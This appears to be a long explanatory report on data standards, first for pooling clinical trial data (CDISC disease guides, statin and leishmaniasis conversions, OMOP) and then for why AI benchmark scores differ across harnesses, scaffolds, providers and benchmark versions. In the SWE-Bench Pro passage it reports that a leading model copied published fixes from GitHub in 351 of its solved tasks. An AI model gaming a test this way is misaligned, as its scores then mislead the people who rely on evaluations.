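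In an invented example, two laboratories receive identical samples that contain 600 picograms of amyloid beta per millilitre. One uses tubes whose walls absorb a sixth of the protein, so it reports 500. The other uses tubes that absorb none and reports 600. Both results can conform fully to the standard, with the code, unit and tube all recorded correctly. Because the tube is on record, an analyst can see a possible reason for the gap and can restrict the comparison to samples stored in the same way. Neville and colleagues present this kind of filtering as a main benefit of the standard. Filtering leaves a smaller sample, however, and the analyst still cannot convert 500 into 600 unless someone has measured how much protein the tubes absorb.

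The only way to prevent the difference is for both laboratories to use the same tubes, which the measurement protocol has to specify. Neville and colleagues warn readers not to confuse CDISC's data standards with protocol standards for collecting biomarkers. They attribute much of ADNI's success to an early agreement that every site would collect data by the same rules and that the study would share all its data.

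A data standard can still influence practice indirectly. ADNI's protocol specified many conditions for scans and samples that other studies had not identified as worth recording. A researcher who consults the guide when planning a trial will at least see that the type of tube matters, but recording it is voluntary. The National Cancer Institute stresses that the guides add no requirements about what to collect, so a company can use the Alzheimer's guide and keep no record of its tubes.

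### Fifty-five diseases in five years

FDA wanted similar guides for many other diseases. In 2011 it drew up a list of priority areas, and that December Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug evaluation centre, announced a goal of producing standards for 55 areas in five years, nicknamed "55n5". The Alzheimer's project was too slow and expensive to repeat for the other areas. *Efficacy Standards For 55 Diseases In 5 Years*, an article in the drug regulation trade publication Pink Sheet, reported that funding was an acute problem and that every later project would have to be faster and cheaper.

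CDISC and C-Path set up the Coalition for Accelerating Standards and Therapies (CFAST) in 2012 to do this. FDA and TransCelerate BioPharma, a nonprofit founded by large drug companies, also took part. TransCelerate gave CDISC access to the industry's staff and money. CFAST's charter required every guide to go through CDISC's consensus process and appear openly on CDISC's website, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *CDISC, C-Path, FDA, TransCelerate and the Global CDISC Community Launch Initiative* (2012). TransCelerate's chief executive hoped for new standards every few months. FDA contributed $2 million in 2013, according to RAPS's *New Clinical Data Standards Intended to Accelerate Development of Alzheimer's, Asthma Treatments* (2014).

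The plan was optimistic from the start. FDA's *Priority Therapeutic Areas for Development* assumed that a narrowly defined project would take no more than 12 months, but the National Cancer Institute reported that guides took 12 to 18. When CFAST launched, Pink Sheet's *FDA Clinical Data Standards-Setting Likely To Run Longer Than Five Years* concluded from CFAST members' timelines that FDA would probably miss the goal.

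The programme produced many guides, but they covered fewer than half of FDA's priority areas. Neville and colleagues count 27 guides by January 2017, most of them written under CFAST. FDA's *Therapeutic Area Standards Initiative Summary Report* (2017) lists 26 areas with a published guide that September, and reports that work had begun or finished on 44 of the 54 areas then on the priority list (81%). That percentage overstates coverage because it includes areas where work had only begun. Three of the 26 published areas (Ebola, malaria and multiple sclerosis) do not appear on the next edition of the list, FDA's *Therapeutic Area (Disease/Domain) Data Standards Prioritization* (2018), so only about 23 of the 54 priority areas had a guide after almost six years.

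CDISC kept publishing guides. The National Cancer Institute counted 32 in May 2019, and the statistics consultancy Cytel counted 46 in June 2022 in *Raising the Awareness for Additional FDA Data Submission Recommendations (Part I)* (2022).

FDA accepts a published guide only after testing whether its reviewers and their software can work with data in the form the guide describes. It supported 10 guides in September 2017 and 24 by March 2022, and the December 2025 edition of FDA's conformance guide still lists 24. The Alzheimer's guide is not among them, even though it was the first and FDA's leaders had signed letters recommending the Alzheimer's standard for future trials. Companies can still use an unlisted guide if they explain why.

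Even if a guide is supported, companies do not have to use its new tables and variables until CDISC has built them into a version of SDTM's implementation guide that FDA supports. CDISC does this often enough that the disease guides have changed the general standard. For example, the 2017 prostate cancer guide used a custom domain for milestones in a patient's disease, and CDISC later made that domain a regular part of SDTM. A guide with such additions is labeled "provisional" until CDISC has added them all to SDTM.

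Several of the guides that FDA supports have gaps. The colorectal cancer guide does not explain how to record the location of the original tumour or the patient's earlier treatments, although FDA recommends that companies provide both. The guide lists the first gap as a known issue, and FDA calls the second an oversight. The prostate cancer guide has no place to record whether a scan was readable, although FDA found that about 10% of the scans in past submissions could not be used to identify tumours in bone. These guides had been through expert and public review, but they still left out information that FDA, the main user of the data, wanted.

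### What researchers used the other guides for

C-Path's consortia helped write guides for several other diseases, often because they wanted to combine existing data, as with Alzheimer's. The Parkinson's disease guide, published in January 2013, included biomarkers and scales doctors use to rate patients' symptoms. Applied Clinical Trials' *Coalition for Accelerating Standards and Therapies (CFAST) Announces a Resource for Parkinson's* (2013) says the guide was meant to help combine data from several studies, make new trials more efficient and help evaluate new drugs.

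Doctors at four American universities and hospitals agreed on the data elements for the guide to polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition in which cysts grow in the kidneys, and a patient foundation provided funding. This guide had a more immediate use. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *C-PATH and CDISC Launch Version 1.0 of the Polycystic Kidney Disease*, the team had already used the standard to combine several patient registries and observational studies and analyse how the disease progresses. Those sources were not drug trials, so the format was useful for more than the submissions CDISC designed it for.

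*Standardized Data Structures in Rare Diseases* (Mullin, Corey and colleagues, 2021) gives more detail on two later guides, one for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys muscle, and one for Huntington's disease, an inherited disease of the brain. Pooling is especially valuable for rare diseases because no single study can recruit many patients. C-Path's Duchenne consortium mapped 15 datasets, with between 14 and 440 people in each, into one database of more than 4,500 people. It then began to build models of how the disease progresses, to design better trials. Only about 1,100 of the 4,500 people had the outcomes and background information that the models needed, because a common format could not fill in what the original studies had not measured.

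These projects suggest that later guides became easier to write. The Duchenne team identified ten major elements to cover. Five already had standard terms, and the rest fitted into existing SDTM domains. For Huntington's disease, most of the biomarkers could reuse structures from guides for other brain diseases. The Alzheimer's team, by contrast, had needed several new domains for its first version.

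The two teams also had to decide whether to include measurements that researchers did not yet make consistently. The Duchenne team left out magnetic resonance imaging of muscle because experts were still working out a common method. The Huntington's team at first left out magnetic resonance spectroscopy, a scan that measures chemicals in the brain, because results varied between hospitals and makes of scanner. During the public review, commenters noted that a growing number of studies used it. The team added it and took comments for another 60 days before publishing the guide in October 2018. Researchers can now record these scans in a common form, but the differences between scanners remain.

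## Can trials be pooled if they did not use a standard from the start?

C-Path built its Alzheimer's and Duchenne databases by converting data that the original studies had recorded in their own formats. The time and money such conversion takes, and the amount of information lost, depend largely on what the original trials recorded and how much of it researchers try to convert.

### Twenty-eight statin trials

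Statins lower cholesterol and help prevent heart attacks and strokes, but concern was growing that they also cause muscle pain and other side effects. In 2016 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, which had already pooled trials to study the benefits of statins, published a plan to gather every adverse event that the large trials had recorded. *Harmonisation of large-scale, heterogeneous individual participant adverse event data from randomised trials* (2022) describes how the group brought together 28 trials with 181,973 participants.

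Most of these trials began well before SDTM existed. Only two supplied data in SDTM format, and their owners had converted it after the trials ended. The 28 trials supplied 845 datasets with 30,495 variables. The group chose a cut-down version of SDTM as its common format. This version used 13 of the 46 available domains and had 121 variables, 13 of which the group created.

The adverse events needed the most work. Seventeen trials had used some version of the MedDRA dictionary, most of the others had used a different dictionary, and many contained free-text descriptions. A program matched 66% of the nearly 1.2 million events to a MedDRA term, but the share ranged from under 5% in some trials to over 90% in others, depending on how each trial had originally coded and laid out its data. Staff coded the other 400,000 events by hand, with at least two people coding each one. The coders did not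 know which treatment a patient had received, so knowing that a patient was on a statin could not make them quicker to label a vague complaint as muscle pain.

Some data owners allowed access only through online platforms, from which the group could export results but not patients' records. It could not merge all the trials into one dataset, so it had to analyse each one separately, using the same definitions, and then combine the results. This required the same conversion as a pooled analysis, although strictly it is not one.

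Reith, Blackwell and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*, used the converted data to check the side effects listed on statin labels. They excluded muscle problems and diabetes, which the group had already studied, and tested 66 others in 19 trials that compared a statin with a placebo. The trials supported a link to statins for only four: two kinds of abnormal liver test, changes in the urine, and swelling. They did not support a link for memory problems, depression or disturbed sleep. The confirmed effects were small. Each year about 0.30% of people on statins had an abnormal result on the main liver test, against 0.22% on placebo, a difference that would be hard to detect in a single trial.

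The conversion was good enough to answer an important medical question. The group reports that the conversion took considerable staff time but gives no hours or costs.

### Converting everything, or only what a question needs

FDA ran an experiment to find out whether it was worth converting old data to a standard format before anyone had a use for them. Vicki Seyfert-Margolis described it at the 2012 workshop where Kush spoke, which the Institute of Medicine's *Sharing Clinical Research Data* (2013) summarises. FDA first converted the data from about 100 old drug applications without deciding what questions the data would be used to answer. This cost about $7 million, or roughly $70,000 per application. Medical experts had to work out how to reorganise the data and reconcile the terminology, and checking the results took a long time. Seyfert-Margolis said that scientific questions ended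 up determining the details of the conversion anyway. Someone studying liver damage, for example, might need the date of every blood test, which someone studying deaths could leave out.

FDA also tried Amalga, a Microsoft program that could take data in various formats and reconcile them only as needed to answer a question. The agency used it to combine data from before and after drugs went on sale, and Seyfert-Margolis said doing so answered many interesting questions. FDA used Amalga on both converted and unconverted data, and the workshop summary gives neither its cost nor its error rate, so it is unclear whether this was better value.

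C-Path knew what it wanted from its Alzheimer's data before it started converting them. Nine companies agreed to share the records of placebo patients from 22 trials, and each had to get internal approval first. Removing identifying details and converting the data took nine months. The resulting database covered 6,100 patients, and C-Path used it to build a model for simulating new trials. Carolyn Compton advised others to check that a converted database will serve a specific purpose, and then to convert only the data they need. She also said that further standardised data are easier to add once a database is in a standard form.

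Johnson & Johnson wanted to use data from its old trials to answer new questions, but its divisions had once been separate companies with different standards. In 2008 and 2009 Eric Perakslis, who later became FDA's chief information officer, led a team that built a system called tranSMART to combine the data. The team adapted software that Harvard researchers had written for hospital records. Perakslis then worked with a European project on severe asthma to connect tranSMART to its research. Within three months, the project had set up a pilot, combined data from several drug companies and begun to analyse them.

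Perakslis attributed this speed mainly to everyone involved having the same goal. The three months also covered only a pilot, which used existing software. tranSMART was a tool for generating hypotheses about biomarkers, and researchers can retest a result of that kind before anyone relies on it. Perakslis acknowledged that reviewing a drug application has different requirements.

Pfizer left older trials out of its ePlacebo project because they were too difficult to combine. It had used consistent data standards for only about a decade, so even trials from the same company could not easily be pooled. The project combined placebo and control patients from hundreds of trials in many diseases, so that researchers could look for events too rare to appear in one trial and perhaps give fewer patients a placebo in future. It had about 20,000 patients by the time of the workshop. The statin researchers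 managed to convert trials from the 1990s, but they had a specific question to justify the work, whereas Pfizer intended ePlacebo for any legitimate research.

*The Next Horizon of Drug Development* describes a much larger pool, from the software company Medidata, with more than six million people from nearly 20,000 trials. Even a large pool may contain few trials that suit a particular question. TransCelerate, the industry nonprofit that took part in CFAST, runs a database of patients who received a placebo or standard care. Nine companies had contributed to it by 2018. *Assessment of Placebo Response in Objective and Subjective Outcome Measures* describes a study that used the database to examine pain and blood tests for inflammation in rheumatoid arthritis, but only five trials in it had lasted at least 24 weeks and supplied the necessary measurements.

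### How long conversion takes

*Data retrieval and harmonisation for individual participant data meta-analysis* (Dahal, Phulgenda and colleagues, 2026) reports how long it took to convert trials in visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, to a format that complied with CDISC's standards. The median was 633 days, and the slowest trial took almost four years. Much of this was probably waiting rather than work. The team had little funding at first, was still designing parts of the format, and had to ask investigators about trials they had finished long before. It asked only 53 questions in total about the 22 trials for which it kept detailed records. The team expects future conversions to be much faster.

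Most of the trials never reached the conversion stage, because the team obtained data from 31 of the 147 trials it looked for. For 42 of the other 116, the investigators had retired, and for 30 the data no longer existed. The team obtained nothing from the 63 trials published before 2000. A data standard would not have saved these files. Age alone does not explain the losses, since the statin group obtained data from trials published in the mid-1990s.

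Negotiating access to trial data can take longer than converting it. *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis* (Ventresca, Schünemann and colleagues, 2020) describes the team's six-and-a-half-year analysis of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, in people with cancer. The team attributes the delays in obtaining data largely to poor communication with the trials' sponsors, frequent changes in the sponsors' policies, and the range of legal, administrative and statistical skills the project required. When they approached investigators directly, getting a dataset took between four months and four years. Their agreements also required them to delete the data within six months of publishing their results, so the next team to study these trials may have to repeat the conversion.

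Cost estimates usually combine conversion with the other work of pooling. The eczema analysis by Van Vogt and colleagues needed one full-time post and a half-time statistician for two years, or three person-years. The full-time post covered searching for trials and negotiating agreements as well as cleaning the data. *Retrieval of Individual Participant Data for Exercise Meta-Analyses* cites an estimate that analysing the individual records from 12 ovarian cancer studies cost more than five times as much as combining their averages. Others put the ratio at eight or more, because the researchers kept working after their funding ended.

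The cost to the trial's owner can be much smaller. According to *Resource implications of preparing individual participant data from a clinical trial*, staff spent 50 hours (£3,185) preparing data for sharing from an epilepsy trial with 2,437 participants, and 39.5 hours (£2,540) on data from a trial with 146 children. They anonymised the data and packaged it for other researchers, which is a separate job from converting several trials to one format.

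### What conversion loses

Kush told the workshop that information is lost when trials gather data in different ways and researchers map the data to a standard later. This often happens because a variable that covers every trial can be only as detailed as the least detailed trial. *Development and use of a flexible data harmonization platform* (Kalter, Sweegers and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a group of trials that record age in years, joined by one that records only whether patients are under 50. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* quotes a pregnancy study that made several similar compromises. The table shows what can be lost through such choices.

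| What the studies recorded | Common form | A question the common form cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Age in years, or only as under 50 and 50 or over | Under 50, or 50 and over | Does the treatment work as well at 75 as at 55? |
| Number of previous births | Previous births: yes or no | Does the risk change with each birth? |
| Type 1 or type 2 diabetes | History of diabetes | Do the two types carry different risks? |
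| Lupus, multiple sclerosis or rheumatoid arthritis | History of autoimmune disease | Is lupus riskier than the others? |

The simplest protection is to keep the original data. The pregnancy researchers kept the number of births for any analysis that could use it, and C-Path kept the original ADAS-Cog layouts. Kalter and colleagues built software to do this for 57 trials of exercise and psychological support in cancer patients. It stores each trial's original data and links every variable and category to a shared dictionary. When a new trial uses different categories, the team can change the dictionary and the links, then generate a new combined dataset.

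Losses can also be small. The statin group coded about 99% of adverse events at MedDRA's most specific level. A few of the exceptions came from data owners who had supplied only broader terms because they feared that specific ones could identify a patient.

Worse, conversion can introduce errors. Suppose a trial's staff enter 999 when they don't know a patient's age. Unless someone marks that code as a missing value, the software will treat the patient as 999 years old. Kalter and colleagues warn that such unmarked codes enter the combined dataset as real numbers and make the analysis wrong.

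*PRIME-IPD SERIES Part 2. Retrieving, checking, and harmonizing data are underappreciated challenges* (Levis, Hattle and Riley, 2021) recommends recalculating each trial's main results, where possible, using the trial's reported methods. If someone had swapped the codes for drug and placebo, the recalculated effect would be in the wrong direction. Reversed codes for sex would not change the overall effect, so an analyst would notice them only by checking the number of women or the results for each sex against the trial's report.

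### OMOP, a format for records that already exist

Hospitals and insurers record data to treat patients and pay bills, so researchers cannot expect them to use a research format from the start. The common data model of the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) relies on converting such records later, much as Batzner and colleagues converted AI results. The model has 400 fields in 40 tables, according to the MIT Jameel Clinic's *Health AI Has a Standards Problem. Researchers Want to Fix It*.

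One hospital might record a diagnosis with a code from an old edition of a medical dictionary, while another uses the new edition. Conversion to OMOP gives both records the same standard code, so the same program can find the patients in either hospital. *The necessity of validity diagnostics when drawing causal inferences from observational data* describes a study of whether people taking a particular drug were at risk of uveitis, an inflammation of the eye. The researchers used five American databases, three of insurance claims and two of health records. Because all five were in OMOP form, they could run the same analysis on each, with identical definitions of patients and cases. Conversion cannot change the fact that the databases covered different populations and captured their data in different ways.

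Converting a hospital's records to OMOP is more work than necessary if researchers need only a simple layout. A team from 14 institutions has proposed a simpler format, the Medical Event Data Standard, for training AI models on health records. It requires only three fields, and software can convert OMOP data to it. Each hospital would use shared code to train a model on its own patients' data, so the hospitals would not have to pool their records.

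### Should researchers standardise early or late?

Kush argued that researchers should agree on a core set of data before their trials begin. Meredith Nahm of Duke University gave the workshop a supporting example. A network of trials run by the US National Institute on Drug Abuse had defined its data the same way throughout, so converting them to SDTM was relatively easy. But companies testing schizophrenia drugs had each defined important variables in their own way, which made it difficult to derive common definitions from their forms afterwards.

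Enrique Aviles of C-Path told Alzforum that collecting data in the standard form takes no more effort than collecting them any other way. That may be true for a new trial, but writing the standard and switching to it also take work. Brian Corrigan of Pfizer pointed out that some drug programmes began more than a decade ago and keep their original format so that all their data match. He thought conversion might not be worthwhile for a programme a week from submitting its application, but that a new programme had good reason to adopt the standard.

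Perakslis preferred to begin with whatever standards were available, because "patients are waiting". He wanted researchers to gather data around one question in a small database, which they could easily revise as standards and definitions changed, instead of building a large warehouse to serve every purpose. He accepted that people would eventually have to align some of the data by hand. He most wanted to rule out bad ideas quickly, so that researchers could discard 60 or 70 hypotheses and concentrate on the one that survived.

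Kush and Perakslis were partly talking about different data. Kush's advice comes too late for trials that have already finished. If the statin group had insisted on trials that used SDTM from the start, it could not have used any of the 28 trials. Perakslis's approach, however, can use only what past trials happened to record. They do disagree about how much to spend on standardising data before anyone knows what question the data will answer.

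Seyfert-Margolis warned against spending too much. She said that a standard does not ensure that data are accurate, as her example of race showed, or fit for a given purpose. She added that a careless conversion can make the data worse or break the link to the original records. She also doubted that anyone could define every standard in advance, and said that FDA was trying to identify the minimum data that needed one.

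Even so, she concluded that collecting data in a standard form is better than converting them later. Her warnings about accuracy and fitness apply equally to data that a company collects in its own format, and standardising early at least avoids the cost and risk of conversion. She added that companies would have to implement the standards the same way across studies. Pfizer had trouble combining trials that had implemented standards differently.

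*A patient-level pooled analysis of treatment-shortening regimens for drug-susceptible pulmonary tuberculosis* used trial data that C-Path had already standardised. Before pooling the data, the researchers still had to compare the trials' protocols, case report forms and data dictionaries, and take their questions to each trial's team.

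## Why do two evaluations of the same AI model give different scores?

AI scores, like the data from the tuberculosis trials, are hard to compare without knowing how each was produced. A score depends on the version of the model and of the benchmark, the prompt, the scaffold, the time and tokens allowed (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes), the provider whose computers run the model, and the scoring rule. Changing one of these can move the score by anywhere from a fraction of a point to more than 30 points.

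### Three harnesses, three scoring rules

LLaMA 65B had two scores on Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In 2023 users of a public leaderboard noticed that the model's score there was far below the one its developers had published. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, tested the model with three harnesses and reported the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* LLaMA scored 63.6 with the code of the benchmark's creators, 63.7 with Stanford University's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), and 48.8 with the harness of EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory.

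The prompts differed only slightly. EleutherAI's harness left out an opening line that named the subject and added "Choices:" before the answers. The scoring rules differed more. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The creators' code compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest. HELM took the most probable of all tokens, even if it was not one of the letters. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including their text.

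The right answer to question 17 of the made-up science test is "B. Mercury". Suppose a model assigns a probability of 30% to "The" as the next word, 20% to B, 10% to A, and 5% each to C and D. It would continue with "Mercury" 40% of the time after "B", and with "Mars" 90% of the time after "A".

| Harness | What it compares | Answer it takes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's creators | A 10%, B 20%, C 5%, D 5% | B | 1 |
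| HELM | Every possible next word, of which "The" is likeliest at 30% | "The" | 0 |
| EleutherAI | "A. Mars" 9%, "B. Mercury" 8%, the others at most 5% | A | 0 |

No fixed correction converts one harness's scores into another's. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 under HELM but only 48.8 under EleutherAI's harness, while GPT-NeoX-20B, a weaker model, scored higher under EleutherAI's harness (33.3) than under HELM (25.6). The ranking also changed, because Falcon 40B, with 57.1 under HELM and 52.7 under EleutherAI's harness, trailed LLaMA 65B under HELM and led it under the other. The harnesses differed in both prompt and scoring, and these figures do not show how much each contributed to the differences. Volunteers later changed EleutherAI's code to match the creators' version.

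The prompt now seems to matter less on simple question-and-answer tests. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The average score ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures, a spread that chance could explain with so few questions. Most developers' own GPQA scores were also close to those from Epoch AI's reruns. One exception was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic had published a score of 65% but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspected a difference in settings but could not identify it, because evaluators often do not report their prompt and temperature.

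### One total, two perplexities

Two evaluators can also report different numbers because they divide the same total by different things. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and a lower figure is better. Researchers use it to check how much damage they have done to a model by compressing it. For each token in the text, a program takes the probability that the model gave to that token and calculates the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. It adds up the losses and divides the total by the number of tokens or by the number of words:

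- perplexity per token = e^(total loss ÷ number of tokens)
- perplexity per word = e^(total loss ÷ number of words)

Batzner and colleagues report that the model Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They state that the total loss behind both figures is identical. If so, dividing the average loss per word by the average loss per token gives the number of tokens per word. These averages are the natural logarithms of the perplexities, 2.174 per word and 1.699 per token, so the model needed about 1.28 tokens per word. A text of 1,000 words would have about 1,280 tokens and a total loss of about 2,174.

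A ratio of 1.28 tokens per word is plausible for English, where a common rule of thumb is four tokens for every three words. Models usually read a common word as one token and split rarer words. However, the same calculation for the other model, OPT-6.7B, gives only 1.05. Models split text differently, but 1.05 would mean that OPT hardly ever split a word, which is unlikely in articles full of names and dates. The per-token and per-word figures also came from separate programs, which may have prepared the text differently, so the total losses may have differed slightly. Checking this would require a record of the total loss and the number of tokens, which can't be worked out from the two perplexities alone.

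The mistake is easy to make because both figures are called "perplexity". Suppose a researcher compresses Llama-2-7B and measures 6.00 per token. The compressed model is worse than the original, which scores 5.47 per token, but anyone who compares 6.00 with the published 8.79 will think compression improved the model.

### Fourteen benchmarks run again

Two evaluations can give different scores even when they use the same harness. Batzner and colleagues ran three open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared each item's score with the one HELM had published. They matched items by prompt text and correct answer. They found matching items for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, and the scores on those items mostly agreed.

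The three combinations with nothing in common all involved Entity Matching, in which a model judges whether two shop listings describe the same product. HELM draws 1,000 pairs of listings using a random procedure that should give the same pairs every time. An update to pandas, a data-handling library, had changed the order of the rows, so the same procedure drew different pairs. The identification numbers still matched for all 1,000 items, so an analyst who joined the records by number would have compared answers to different questions, as with the Alzheimer's forms.

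On a test of reasoning in everyday language, the official records for Pythia contained only empty answers, which all scored zero. In the rerun, which used Hugging Face's software instead of the official run's outside provider, Pythia gave real answers and earned a low score. Pythia had produced text in the official run too, but each answer began with a line break, and HELM's settings cut off everything from the first line break onwards. Batzner and colleagues could see the empty answers in the converted records, but they had to search HELM's original files and code to find the cause.

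On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of each model's scores agreed. Some disagreement is normal because the benchmark uses a high temperature. The official records also contained only one answer per question, whereas the rerun saved five. A few smaller differences remained on other benchmarks, mainly in Pythia's answers, and the records were not detailed enough to explain them.

### The same model in different scaffolds

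Batzner and colleagues also collected agents' results for several pairings of model and scaffold, including these from CocoaBench, which tests general digital agents, and CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers:

| Benchmark and model | Scaffold | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CocoaBench, GPT-5.4 | Codex | 45.1% | $111 |
| | OpenClaw | 45.1% | $166 |
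| | Cocoa Agent | 36.6% | $342 |
| CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 77.8% | $87 |
| | CORE-Agent | 42.2% | $169 |
| CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Code | 42.2% | $332 |
| | CORE-Agent | 51.1% | $412 |

On CocoaBench, replacing Codex with OpenClaw raised the cost by half and left GPT-5.4's accuracy unchanged. On CORE-Bench Hard, replacing CORE-Agent with Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 36 points and lowered Opus 4.1's by 9. An evaluator using CORE-Agent would have ranked Opus 4.1 above the newer Opus 4.5. The benchmark has only 45 tasks, so the drop for Opus 4.1 was four tasks and could be due to chance. The gain for Opus 4.5 was 16 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

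Agents' scores vary by chance even when nothing in the set-up changes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real software. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Setting the temperature to zero, which should remove most of the randomness, did not make the scores stable. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o got 10 of 15 tasks correct on a customer service test with one scaffold and 6 after a change of scaffold, but with so few tasks a swing of two could come from chance alone.

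In larger tests on SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to Epoch AI.

More recent models seem less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, at least on software tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could not have helped them much. Kimi K3 still used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

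Scaffolds also limit what a leaderboard can show about the models themselves. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably their rankings would hold under new test conditions. For fixed combinations of model and scaffold, reliability on new tasks was between 0.94 and 0.99. Reliability was between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models, which should also hold when the scaffold changes. Adding more similar tasks, however many, would raise reliability for the models by no more than about 0.10, because most of the uncertainty comes from testing so few scaffolds.

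### Memory, time and tokens

An agent that runs programs needs memory and processing power, and evaluators provide different amounts. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured the effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks the same and tried six levels of computing resources. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than at the strictest level, where the system ended a run as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

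Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended level cut the share of runs that failed for technical reasons from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly moved because most of those runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut technical failures by another 1.6 percentage points and raised the score by almost 4 points. The test had become easier because agents could now install large software packages and use methods that had previously run out of memory. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less computing power, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads smaller than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

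Time limits can also stop a model from completing tasks it is able to do. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task, and 78 of the 642 runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit. In 65 of these the unfinished work passed anyway, so the limit caused at most 13 failures and lowered the score by at most 2 percentage points. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and the strongest models rarely need that long.

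A cap on tokens can affect scores more. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of hacking agents whose performance kept rising by a similar amount each time the number of tokens grew tenfold. Two evaluators who gave the same agent budgets of one million and 100 million tokens could therefore report very different scores and both be right. Models also use tokens at different rates. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and sometimes hit the output length limit, whereas Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. The benchmark's team had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs, which might have helped Sonnet 5.

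### The company that runs the model

Anyone may run an open model, so many companies sell access to the same one, but they do not all run it the same way. Some store the model's numbers less precisely to save money, limit the length of its answers, or run different software to interpret its requests to use tools.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, began in August to measure how a model's scores differ between providers. It runs its own copy of each model as the developer recommends and compares every provider's scores with that copy's. On a test of how well models use tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 37% on the company's copy and 22% through some providers. Some providers of GLM-5.2 cut off its reasoning so early that its score on a set of hard academic questions fell by half or more. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, most providers' scores matched the company's copy within the margin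 of error.

Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares 15 providers on three tests combined. The providers' results range from 78% to 104% of the reference score. A provider is unlikely to improve the model, so the figures above 100% indicate that part of the spread is noise.

The format of an evaluator's requests to a provider can have a similar effect. Epoch AI notes that the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer service benchmark between its own format and the generic one that most providers accept. MiniMax had an interest in promoting its format, but OpenAI also reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer format.

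### Tests and models that change

Benchmarks contain mistakes, and correcting them changes the scores. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026), released in May 2026, fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. In one task, the instructions had specified one database language while the scoring program required another. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, gained 12.1% from the corrections.

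Revising a benchmark can also lower scores. In SWE-Bench Pro, agents fix problems in public software projects, and the real fixes are available online. Before Dan and colleagues closed off the internet, one leading model copied published solutions in 351 of the tasks it solved. When it couldn't access GitHub, which hosts the projects, it solved only 237 of those tasks again. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, so scores on the old and new versions are hardly comparable.

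A faulty scoring rule can change scores just as much when the tasks stay the same. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring error in one benchmark led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that overly strict marking on CORE-Bench led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5. The CORE-Bench scores that seem to show a scaffold's effect therefore also depend on the evaluators' marking rules.

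Evaluators do not always run the whole test, either. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of technical problems. Leaving out 23 tasks that a model could not solve would raise its score from 70% to 73%.

A model's name can be just as ambiguous. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Epoch AI tested was a new release under an existing name, so a result without a date could belong to either version. Many models also let the user choose how much the model reasons before answering. Hardy and colleagues treat GPT-5 at high and at minimal reasoning effort as two different models.

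### Which differences would better records resolve?

The Terminal-Bench team now numbers its versions by how much work each change creates for evaluators, who can regrade saved answers if only the scoring has changed but must run the test again if the tasks or the agent's working conditions have changed. Similarly, when two evaluations give different scores, better records could resolve differences caused by scoring, but differences caused by the tasks or working conditions require a common protocol.

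| Cause of the difference | What a full record allows | What only a common protocol would do |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of the result, as with perplexity | Converting one figure into the other | Nothing more is needed |
| Scoring rule | Regrading both sets of answers by one rule | Nothing more is needed, if the record holds everything the rule uses |
| Selection of questions | Comparing the questions that both tests used | Give every model the same questions |
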